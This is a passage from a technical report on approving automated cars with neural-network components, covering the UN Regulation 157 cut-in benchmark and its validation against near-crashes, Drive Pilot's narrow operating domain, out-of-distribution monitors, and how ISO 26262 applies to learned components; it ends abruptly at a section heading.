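When CFS is zero, the simulated driver brakes at PFS × 4 metres per second squared, where 4 is the limit of comfortable braking. When CFS is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 + 2 × CFS, up to 6. The driver starts braking after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

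When the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in at 40 km/h, the proactive metric starts to rise at a gap of about 42 metres and reaches 1 at about 29 metres. If the automated car has not yet slowed down, the critical metric rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks from about 8.0 to 6.7 metres. The reaction-time model would not brake until the gap was down to 11 metres, where the TTC is 2 seconds, so the two models of a "competent and careful" driver behave very differently in the same situation.

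### Tests against real drivers

The Joint Research Centre tested four models, including the cut-in formula and both simulated drivers, against recordings of everyday traffic on German motorways. Mattas and colleagues judged their own fuzzy model the most suitable, and it then went into the proposal to amend Regulation 157. But everyday traffic is a weak test of a benchmark for emergencies, and the fuzzy model's developers ran the comparison themselves.

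Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, applied both simulated drivers to real near-crashes. Their data came from SHRP2, an American study that used cameras and radar to record the ordinary driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search of the database produced 685 dangerous cut-ins. They analysed only 38 of these, because they limited how many they reviewed and excluded cases for reasons such as poor video, very low speed and driver distraction. They also excluded drivers who had steered instead of braking, because the simulated drivers can only brake.

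For each near-crash, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video and removed the real driver's braking. They kept the following car at constant speed until the simulated driver braked. When the simulated driver did not react, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

| Result in 38 near-crashes | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
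| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The reaction-time model crashed in three cases where real drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Of the real drivers, 63% reacted before the other car had left its lane, compared with 35% for the reaction-time model and 71% for the fuzzy model.

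Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate, and the comparison favours the humans somewhat, because in a near-crash the driver avoided the collision. This bias probably matters little, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. In a preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report that 66% of the drivers in their sample were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. They believe the sample is closer to average drivers, or even to less safe ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, and the reaction-time model falls further short than the table suggests.

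The fuzzy model has the opposite weakness. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. The cause is its sideways check. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane is travelling at 40 km/h, 20 metres ahead and 1.7 metres to the side. If the slower car drifts towards the automated car at 0.4 metres per second, it would close the sideways gap in 4.25 seconds. With both cars 4.5 metres long, the automated car needs 5.2 seconds to pass. The model therefore detects a risk and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, even if the other driver is only wandering within the lane.

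Mattas and colleagues had already argued for early braking on the grounds that an automated car is responsible for avoiding emergencies, like a defensive driver, whereas an emergency system in an ordinary car has to act at the last moment. Unnecessary braking also matters less in a benchmark than in a real car, because the benchmark only sorts collisions into preventable and unpreventable. But unnecessary braking can still make it sort them wrongly. If the simulated driver brakes for a harmless drift and the other car then swerves across, the collision counts as preventable, although a careful human might have hit the other car.

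An error in the reaction-time model is more serious for safety. When the modelled driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, so an automated car may be excused for a crash that an ordinary person would have avoided. Until the models improve, an authority should ask for results against both models and make the manufacturer explain every case where the results differ.

The preprint argued that an automated car should generally brake neither earlier nor later than the benchmark's simulated driver. The published article instead accepts that the car may react at a different time and still be safe, partly because it can steer as well as brake, but says the differences should be discussed thoroughly. This is a better rule for a learned component, which may have good reasons to brake at a moment no human would choose.

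Olleja (2026) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, that nobody has yet confirmed that the two models behave like competent and careful drivers. Olleja proposes defining the start of a lane change by sideways speed as well as position, which would address the cause of the three crashes. Other groups are working on replacements. The EU-funded project i4Driving has developed a library of human driver models as a safety baseline for automated driving, according to CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours*. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published a model of an attentive driver who reacts when events contradict expectations.

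Outside Regulation 157, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in a report for the British transport ministry. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, argues that such drivers adjust to the context. Near a school at drop-off time, for example, a careful driver slows down before any child runs into the road. A benchmark that starts when the danger appears does not measure this precaution. Regulation 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards cars that cut in, but does not quantify it.

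*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes one way to measure careful driving more broadly. Expert assessors rate human drivers on the road, and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges for quantities such as following distance. The only proof of concept so far covers keeping distance on motorways.

### From three scenarios to a catalogue

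Annex 3 is a small example of scenario-based testing, in which engineers describe traffic situations and check the system in each one. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* (2024) explains the four levels of detail that the German PEGASUS project introduced. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a speed difference of 10 to 50 km/h. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, and a test case specifies all remaining conditions so a laboratory can run it.

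Recorded traffic can supply the values, but it contains few emergencies. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) searched recordings of German motorways for scenarios that fit the regulation's original version and found 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of braking. The hardest braking in these scenarios was 3.3 metres per second squared, while the regulation's track tests specify 6. The recordings contained harder braking, but often at speeds above the range the search allowed.

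Larger collections need a way to choose the cases worth testing. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each kind occurs. It divided cut-ins into a grid of 3,420 scenarios and kept the 342 most critical, using a standard mathematical model of a human driver to judge how challenging each one was. This selection could leave out scenarios that a neural network would have trouble with.

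An assessor also cannot assume that a system that passes two neighbouring tests will pass every test between them. In the simulations in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022), more aggressive cut-ins caused more collisions, as expected, but the driving system's response to combinations of the other car's parameters was "non-obvious". Testing a fine grid of speeds and distances reduces the problem, but the grid soon becomes unmanageable if it also has to cover appearance. Ten types of vehicle in ten kinds of light would turn 3,420 scenarios into 342,000.

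Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite and propose linking Europe's separate databases so that a manufacturer can search them together. If a database also records how often each scenario occurs, engineers can combine that frequency with the simulated chance and severity of a crash to estimate the total risk. European projects are still developing ways to measure how completely a database covers an operational design domain (ODD).

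*Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) notes that the regulation's scenario begins with the lane change, and starts its own scenarios a few seconds earlier. Those seconds are important for a network that predicts what other drivers will do. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, tested a car with such networks on a French proving ground. Detecting eye contact with a dummy whose head could turn helped the car respond sooner. In the cyclist tests, however, the dummy did nothing that a network could have predicted, so the tests could not show whether prediction helped. The researchers also warn that manufacturers can tune a system to known test conditions, and that closed tracks make this easier because the scenarios vary little.

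### Applying the benchmark to a neural network

The benchmark avoids the problem of the missing specification because it tests only whether the automated car hits the other car. Nobody has to define which pixels make up a car. The same test works for any software, so it remains valid when a manufacturer replaces hand-written planning with a trained network. Its result is also clear, apart from disputes about how to program the simulated drivers. If a planning network receives accurate information about surrounding traffic, engineers can run thousands of simulated cut-ins to find the combinations of conditions in which it brakes too late.

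For a perception network, the benchmark is much less informative. Both simulated drivers receive the other car's exact position and speed, so they never overlook it. The cut-in formula is stricter in principle, because it depends on whether the other car's movement was visible and still applies if the network missed it. It allows little time for a late detection. In the example at 60 and 40 km/h, a system that reacted half a second later than the formula assumes would hit the other car before its brakes took effect.

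The formula and the simulated drivers use the same values for a white van in low sun as for a dark car under cloud. Annex 3 permits additional parameters, such as lighting and road curvature, but does not require them. Its worked simulations go up only to 60 km/h. The annex covers a tyre lying in the lane or a person walking away from a broken-down car only if another vehicle reveals them by changing lanes.

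Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulated scenario tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting overall driving quality. For a learned component, an auditor also needs to know which parts of the system the simulation included. If the manufacturer fed the cars' true positions directly to the planning software, even a perfect score over thousands of cut-ins is no evidence of how well the network detects the other car in the camera image.

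## Mercedes Drive Pilot and the narrow operating domain

The cut-in benchmark assumes that the automated car has detected the other vehicle. A manufacturer can make that assumption safer by restricting the system to roads and conditions where detection is comparatively easy. Mercedes-Benz took this approach with Drive Pilot, the first system approved under Regulation 157.

### Three level 3 systems and their conditions

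Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) granted the approval on 2 December 2021, as Hübner (2021) reported in *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot on 13,191 kilometres of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h and only in dense traffic (Mercedes-Benz, 2021). While the system drives, the person behind the wheel may read, shop online or watch a film.

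In December 2024 the KBA approved an update that raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the update changed only the software, and existing cars received it free. But a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 70 metres from 95 km/h, so the same sensors now had to detect obstacles much further ahead. The KBA limited the approval to driving in daylight and good weather, in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front helps with perception because its driver will usually brake or swerve for an obstacle before the automated car reaches it.

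Honda had a level 3 car a year before Mercedes. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) approved the Honda Legend on 11 November 2020, before Regulation 157 came into force, using national standards it had set that March (MLIT's *世界初！ 自動運転車（レベル３）の型式指定を行いました* (2020)). According to MLIT's summary, *自動運行装置の概要*, the system can start below about 30 km/h and continue up to about 50 km/h, in congested traffic, with the vehicles ahead and behind driving near the middle of the lane.

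The Japanese weather condition is unusual because it excludes heavy rain, snow, dense fog and strong backlight only when they prevent the system from recognising the lane or nearby vehicles. An inspector cannot check this by measuring the weather, because the domain ends where the system's perception stops working, and the system itself has to detect that. California DMV (2023) used a similar clause when it permitted Drive Pilot on some of the state's highways. Besides heavy rain, heavy fog and construction zones, the permit excludes "weather conditions that are determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT".

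BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed in Germany in March 2024. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* presents it as the first such system that also works in the dark. The system does not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG.

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
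| Top speed | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Light | No blinding backlight | Daylight | Day and night |
| Price | 11 million yen for the whole car | From 5,950 euros extra | 6,000 euros extra |
| Fate | 100 cars, lease only | Dropped from the S-Class in 2026 | Dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 |

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

None of the three systems sold widely. Honda planned only 100 cars, although it had simulated about 10 million traffic situations and driven 1.3 million kilometres of expressway tests (Honda, 2021). Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, few customers would pay thousands of euros for a system with so many restrictions. Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a level 3 system state by state in the United States was still complex.

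BMW confirmed in March 2026 that it was dropping its own level 3 system because demand was too low to make a profit. A month earlier, the BMW 7 Series, the Mercedes S-Class and the electric Mercedes EQS were the only cars offered in Germany with level 3 driving, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) describes the whole Drive Pilot programme as paused.

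Both companies replaced level 3 with level 2 systems that do more and cost less. BMW charges 1,450 euros for one that steers at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches the road. Mercedes has a system that also handles city streets, and will offer it to selected Californian owners from December 2026, as Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Level 2 systems can have a wider domain because the driver is expected to catch their mistakes. For level 3, the makers had to show that the car was safe without a watching driver. They could show this only for a domain that turned out to be too small for the systems to sell. Mercedes is working on a level 3 system for speeds up to about 130 km/h, and BMW says it will return to higher levels when it can make money from them.

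The operational design domain (ODD) also limits where an approval is useful. RDW requires the maker to name the countries for which it seeks approval, and Britain checks whether it is one of them. Before adding a car approved under Regulation 157 to the country's official list of self-driving vehicles, the British authority looks for evidence that the maker has validated the system on British roads and that the system can follow British traffic rules (Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The review does not reopen the foreign approval, which Britain must still recognise. In May 2026 the list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty.

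### How the car detects that it is leaving its domain

Some limits of the domain are fixed locations, such as the end of a motorway, a tunnel or a toll station. Mercedes stores these in a high-definition map, and the system will not drive outside the permitted stretches. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE POLOT* (2023), a description of the system for the American market, explains that the car finds its position on the map by two independent methods. One uses satellite positioning with live corrections, and the other compares landmarks on the map, such as signs, poles and guardrails, with those the sensors detect. If the two positions disagree, the car's estimated location may be wrong.

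Weather, light and roadworks change too quickly for a map alone to track. Drive Pilot therefore has a wetness sensor in the wheel well, and the car receives reports of accidents and roadworks over a data link. It also monitors how well its sensors are performing. If heavy rain shortens the distance at which the lidar (a laser scanner) gets usable reflections, the car can detect that conditions have become unsuitable without identifying the rain. Regulation 157 requires a strategy for detecting conditions that reduce the detection range, and allows the system to respond by slowing down as well as by handing control back to the driver.

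If the lane markings fade, the system can follow the map for a short time, but it prompts the driver to take over if the markings do not reappear. It also prompts a takeover when its microphones and cameras detect an approaching emergency vehicle.

The exit then follows a fixed sequence:

1. The system issues a transition demand, with a pulsing red display and sounds or vibration, and interrupts whatever the driver is watching on the screen.
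2. It keeps driving while it waits, and still brakes or steers to avoid a collision.
3. If the driver does not respond, it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing the car to a stop and switching on the hazard lights.
4. Once the car is stationary, it calls for help and unlocks the doors.

Duplicate steering, braking and power systems let the car complete this sequence after a single fault. A camera monitors the driver throughout, because the sequence works best if the driver is awake and in the seat.

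If a limit is known in advance, Regulation 157 requires the transition demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected limit, such as a sudden bank of fog, the demand comes only when the system detects the problem. Unless there is a severe failure, the minimum risk manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the demand, and it normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that holds 95 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate travels about 350 metres before it stops. The maker therefore has to show that the system can drive safely for a short distance outside its domain, with sensors that may already be impaired.

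### What a narrow domain achieves

Drive Pilot's safety case does not need to cover traffic lights, oncoming cars in the next lane or cyclists at junctions, because the roads in its narrow domain have none of these. Low speed also makes the remaining errors less harmful, since a car at 60 km/h has roughly a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 130 km/h.

A narrow operating domain also makes it possible to complete some kinds of testing. Mercedes committed to evaluating the system on every section of American highway where it would operate before releasing it to customers. A test car could cover all 13,191 kilometres of the German network in about 220 hours at 60 km/h. An auditor can ask for the results section by section and see whether any are missing, but can't do the same for everything that might appear on those roads, because no comparable list exists.

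Mercedes can widen the domain in steps as evidence accumulates. The increase to 95 km/h was one step, and Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced another, a software update that made the system available in certain construction zones. At each step, the authority has to judge only the added conditions and their effect on the existing argument, which is much easier than approving a car for all roads at once.

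The driver gives the car a safe fallback that a driverless taxi lacks, but only when the system detects that the driver needs to take over. Mercedes explicitly does not rely on the driver to manage an urgent hazard. If the network misses an obstacle, the car will not request a takeover, and a driver who is reading an email will not notice the obstacle either.

### Unfamiliar objects inside the domain

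ISO 34503, the international standard for describing operating domains, sorts conditions into three groups: scenery (such as road type and lane markings), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (the kinds and density of traffic, and the car's own speed). A shared vocabulary helps an auditor compare domains and notice what a maker has left out. A maker can also express a condition such as "no heavy rain" as a limit in millimetres per hour.

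Even a complete description in these terms leaves out conditions that can affect a neural network's performance. Draft guidance on the new UN rules for automated driving treated traffic behaviour as part of the ODD. In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed a correction because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Two roads can therefore have the same declared domain even if drivers on one routinely cut in at half the distance typical of the other. A network that learned to predict lane changes on the calmer road may predict badly on the other.

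The same problem affects perception. Suppose the car is in a traffic jam on a dry German motorway in the afternoon, behind a truck carrying steel pipes that stick out three metres past its tail lights. The road is mapped, the light is good, the lane markings are clear and there is a vehicle in front, so every declared condition holds. But the network was trained on thousands of trucks whose rear ends are level with their tail lights, and it places the back of this one there too. The car closes to what it calculates as a safe gap, and its windscreen hits the pipes.

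Other sensors reduce this risk. Lidar measures the distance to a surface whatever the object is, so it may well detect the ends of the pipes. The software must then determine whether the reflection matters. Mercedes compares radar data with camera and lidar data partly to avoid braking for irrelevant objects such as overpasses, and a few reflections at windscreen height with empty road beneath them partly resemble an overpass. The example is invented, and Drive Pilot may handle it correctly. But none of the checks on location, weather or sensor condition would have prompted a transition demand, since the car was within its domain and its sensors were working.

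### Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

One possible remedy is a monitor that detects out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest monitor uses the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects gives a score to each class it was trained on, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is low. But a network may give a high score to an object unlike any in its training data, because it divides the scores among only those classes. Other monitors measure how far the network's internal response to an image is from its responses to training images, or compare the outputs of several networks.

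*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a public benchmark for this task. One of its two test sets contains 100 street images with unusual objects, such as animals or unfamiliar vehicles, and the monitor must mark the pixels that belong to them. The usual measure is the share of ordinary pixels the monitor wrongly flags when its alarm threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The simple confidence method wrongly flagged about 72% of ordinary pixels. The best methods on the leaderboard have since reduced this to below 5%.

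This is a large improvement, but it does not yet give an authority a usable failure rate. The measure allows the monitor to miss 5% of the unfamiliar pixels, and these could include every pixel of a small, distant object, the kind the car most needs to detect early. A hundred images are also too few to support a claim about rare events. And people chose the images because the objects looked strange to them, so the truck with the pipes might not have qualified.

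False alarms are the harder obstacle in practice. A monitor that checks 20 images a second would check 720,000 in ten hours of driving. If each alarm triggers a transition demand, the monitor may wrongly flag only about one image in 720,000 to keep needless demands to one in that time. Waiting for alarms in several consecutive images would filter out many false alarms, but at 95 km/h the car travels 13 metres in each half-second of waiting.

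Even that low rate might be too high. If a dangerous unfamiliar object appears once in 1,000 hours, the driver would receive about 100 needless demands for every justified one, and would probably learn to take them less seriously. The maker could instead use the alarm to make the car slow down or leave a larger gap. A false alarm would then do less harm, but unnecessary braking on a motorway is also risky.

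Even a monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar inputs can miss a network's errors and raise alarms when the network is right. The network may correctly detect a truck painted in a pattern it has never met, which would trigger an alarm, and overlook an ordinary grey truck that resembles many in its training data, which would not. The authority therefore needs to know how many of the network's *errors* the monitor catches on data that the maker did not use to build the network or the monitor. That figure is more relevant to the safety case than a benchmark score.

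### Describing the domain by its data

A manufacturer could reply that the problem is crude descriptions of the domain, and that the training data can supply better ones. It would report how many images it has for each combination of sun angle, road surface, vehicle type and so on, instead of declaring "daylight". It would then restrict the system to combinations with enough images and a low measured error rate.

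Narrowing the operating domain works well for some weaknesses. Suppose tests show that a network often misses grey trucks when the sun is straight ahead and less than ten degrees above the horizon. The maker can exclude that condition, and the car can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and its own heading. An auditor can easily understand the new limit, and the car can enforce it without a neural network. Honda's exclusion of strong backlight addresses the same weakness less precisely.

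But as in a grid of cut-in tests, the combinations multiply quickly, and twelve attributes with five values each give about 244 million. There are only 1,650 pairs of values, so covering every pair is feasible, and an authority could reasonably ask for the number of images and the error rate for each. This would expose many gaps, but not a failure that occurs only when three attributes combine, or one that depends on an attribute nobody recorded, such as how far a load sticks out behind a truck.

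A more radical version defines the domain by the network's internal responses instead of human categories. The system may drive only while its inputs produce responses close to those for the training images. This covers attributes that nobody has named, but it makes the test for being inside the domain an out-of-distribution monitor, with the same missed objects and false alarms. If the network responds to the truck with the pipes as it does to any other truck, the monitor will classify the scene as familiar.

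Such a boundary also makes approval harder. The maker cannot tell a driver in advance where the system will work, and an auditor cannot judge from the description whether the domain is sensible. Retraining changes the network's internal responses, so it would move the boundary even if the maker's declaration stayed the same. A maker would do better to keep the readable limits for the driver and the authority, and add the coverage figures and the monitor's measured performance as evidence about the network within those limits.

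## ISO 26262 applied to a neural network

Restricting the operating domain does not establish how reliably the network works within it. For ordinary software, carmakers address reliability with ISO 26262, one of the two standards that auditors are expected to know under Regulation 157. The standard prescribes how rigorously carmakers must develop a program, with stricter methods for functions that could kill people, but does not require them to measure how often the program goes wrong. It assumes that rigorous development leaves few dangerous mistakes. Many of its methods also assume that a person wrote the program from a list of requirements.

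### From a hazard to tested code

The work starts in what ISO (2018) calls the concept phase, with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the malfunctions that could hurt someone and rate each one, in a particular driving situation, on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in that situation. E3 means about once a month for an average driver, and E4 means on almost every drive.
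- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. At C3, fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, engineers can find the level by adding them. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, the maker's ordinary quality management is enough.

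Suppose a level 3 automated car at 80 km/h on a motorway fails to brake for a stopped car. The crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. If an average driver reaches the tail of a traffic jam about once a month, the exposure is E3. The driver may be reading, so the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If customers use the system mainly to commute through daily jams, the exposure rises to E4 and the ASIL to D. In a level 2 car, whose driver is watching the road, the engineers might choose C2 and arrive at ASIL B or C. The same failure can therefore receive three different ASILs, so an auditor should ask how the maker chose its ratings.

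The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane", which carries the same ASIL as the hazard. They break the goal down into requirements for the system, then for hardware and software, and finally for single units of code. One unit might have to request full braking within 50 milliseconds after the gap falls below a calculated limit. Engineers draw this process as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, programmers write the code at the bottom, and tests proceed up the right side, from single units to the whole car. An auditor can therefore trace any unit of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

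ISO 26262 calls for more methods at higher ASILs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job. The standard makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A or B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

### The Waterloo assessment

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, also made an early count of the standard's methods that a learned component can use. Part 6, which covers software, contained 34 techniques for single units of code, and about 40% of them did not apply to machine learning. Some of the others applied directly, often because they do not depend on how the unit works internally, and the rest needed adapting.

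In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed every requirement in Part 6 of the standard's first edition, from 2011. They considered networks that learn from labelled examples and form one component of an otherwise hand-designed system. They judged whether each requirement still made sense for such a component and proposed a change where it did not. The requirements referred to 83 methods, from naming conventions to formal proof.

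Two obstacles accounted for most of the trouble: the lack of a complete specification, and the difficulty of interpreting what a network has learned. To measure the effect of each, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score for every ASIL *a*:

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) × *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

Both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. *R* is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. *C* is 1 if engineers can still use the method despite the obstacle and 0 if not. If one highly recommended method still works and two recommended ones do not, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the four levels. "Verification" here means checking each design step against the one before it, for example by review or proof.

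| Obstacle | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A perception network usually has both problems at once, a combination the table leaves out. Any method that works for such a network must also work when only one problem is present, so the network's score cannot exceed 0.26 for verification or 0.52 for testing.

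Salay and Czarnecki proposed adding twelve requirements to ISO 26262 and amending three existing ones. Developers would have to show that they need machine learning, and write an ordinary program if they can specify the task completely. They would also have to specify the data as well as the behaviour, choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and analyse why each test passed or failed.

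The assessment is now dated, since it covers an edition that ISO replaced in 2018 and its authors described the safe use of machine learning as a field in its infancy. It also records the judgements of two researchers, who did not take a real network through the amended process. The scores count a method as usable even if it reveals very little about a network, so they probably overstate how much assurance remains.

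### Requirements that cannot be complete

In the braking example, tracing fails at the requirement "detect every stationary vehicle at 80 metres". Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training set cannot replace the missing specification. It covers only its own examples, not the uncollected inputs that a specification would also cover. The training procedure fits the network to those examples, so the network's agreement with them is not an independent check.

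They propose instead to write the strongest possible partial specification and to add requirements for the dataset. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and also concluded that the specification must now cover the data and the learning process.

One kind of partial specification is a necessary condition, such as "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall". If the network reports a pedestrian of 10 feet, the car can reject the report. Another is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the answer the same. If *F* is the network, *I* an image and *g* a function that adds snow to it, then

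*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

An engineer can test this on millions of images without knowing the right answer for any of them.

Both kinds are requirements that an auditor can trace, but neither protects much against a missed vehicle. The height rule applies only to objects that the network has reported, and a network that misses a truck both with and without snow still satisfies the invariant. A sufficient condition would help more, for example that anything with two connected legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian. But to apply it, the software must first recognise a leg, which is as hard to specify as a pedestrian.

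Salay and Czarnecki also suggest replacing a requirement that engineers cannot specify with a stricter one that they can. For example, a car that avoids every obstacle within 10 metres also avoids every pedestrian there, and engineers can program obstacle detection using radar and lidar. This is good advice at low speed, but on a motorway the car has to react to objects much further away without braking sharply for harmless ones. The program then has to decide which obstacles matter, which is again difficult to specify.

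### Reviews and code coverage

In a walkthrough, a programmer explains code to colleagues, who look for mistakes. A network's learned behaviour is stored in millions of numbers, and colleagues would learn nothing from reading them. The standard's design principles for code restrict pointers and prohibit recursion and unconditional jumps, none of which occur in trained parameters. A developer could meet all of these requirements without making the network any safer. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, already sees a "tick box" mentality in some ordinary projects.

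Salay and colleagues would rewrite such rules in terms of their purpose. The rule against using one variable name for several things helps reviewers notice mistakes, so the standard could instead require any accepted method of making a component clearer. For a network, this might be a heat map that shows which parts of an image influenced the result. A network that recognises trucks mainly by the shadow beneath them might pass every test in sunshine and fail under cloud, and engineers would learn of the problem beforehand only from the heat map. Salay and Czarnecki would accept only explanations that describe the network's actual calculation. Some tools are instead trained to produce the reasons a person might give, which can sound convincing but be wrong.

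Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that have run, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that have occurred. The strictest of the three measures in Part 6, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. If a program brakes when an object is in the lane and the gap is closing, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. Engineers can use gaps in coverage to find the rules they have not yet tested.

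The software that runs a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Testing it on one picture of an empty road therefore executes nearly all of its code, so statement coverage approaches 100% even if no test image contains a truck.

Researchers have proposed replacements such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small units of calculation) that at least one test activates. Salay and Czarnecki accept these as a way to achieve the original aim. But 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off have up to 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations, and tests can activate every neuron while producing only a few of those combinations. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the network will detect an unusual truck, although low coverage is a useful sign that the test images are too alike.

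### Wrong outputs without a fault

Ward divides the causes of unsafe behaviour into malfunctions, malicious actions and the intended behaviour itself, and ISO 26262 covers only the first. If a network misses a grey truck in low sun while the camera and the computer are working and the parameters are exactly those the engineers released, it is debatable whether anything has malfunctioned.

Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning has its own types of fault, such as errors in the training set, an unsuitable network layout or a flawed learning algorithm. They see no need for a new kind of failure analysis, because all these faults lead to the same familiar failure, a wrong output for some input. This approach is sensible for mislabelled images, which engineers can find and correct. It works less well for errors that remain when nobody can identify a mistake in the data or the training,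 which are the cases ISO 21448 was written for.

The remaining errors also conflict with how the standard treats tests. Salay and Czarnecki interpret it as treating every failure on a test set as serious at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate all errors on inputs they know about. A trained network normally still fails some of its tests, and retraining to correct one failure may cause another.

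ISO 26262 tolerates a small failure rate in hardware because no one can prevent every random breakdown. This approach suits a neural network less well, because a memory chip breaks in one car, whereas a network's error can recur in every car that meets the same scene. A million test images would also be far too few to show that a network meets the usual ASIL D hardware target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. At 20 images a second, they correspond to 14 hours of driving. Carefully chosen images are worth more than the same amount of ordinary driving, but hardly millions of times more.

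### What still applies in full

Much of the system around the network needs no new methods, because its processors, memory and wiring fail in the same ways as those in any other car. The standard's hardware part, which ISO (2026) is revising, requires engineers to evaluate how random hardware failures could violate a safety goal. A disturbance that flips one bit in memory may change one of the network's parameters, but error-correcting memory can detect the error. Engineers can also deliberately alter parameters or break connections to see how the system responds.

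The standard also covers sensors. A camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image has malfunctioned, and the computer can detect this from a counter in each image. The standard does not cover whether a working camera produces an image in which the network can recognise a truck.

Unlike the network itself, the code that runs it has a complete requirement: given these parameters and this image, it must produce these numbers within, say, 50 milliseconds. Engineers can run the same images on a reference computer and on the car's chip and compare the results. This comparison matters because makers often compress a network to fit the chip, and an error at that stage could invalidate earlier test results.

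Ward also stresses freedom from interference, meaning that one piece of software must not disturb another. For example, an entertainment program that takes too much processor time could delay the detection of a truck. This separation is harder to demonstrate now that carmakers run more functions on a few central computers, but the principle applies unchanged to a neural network.

### Two networks as independent channels

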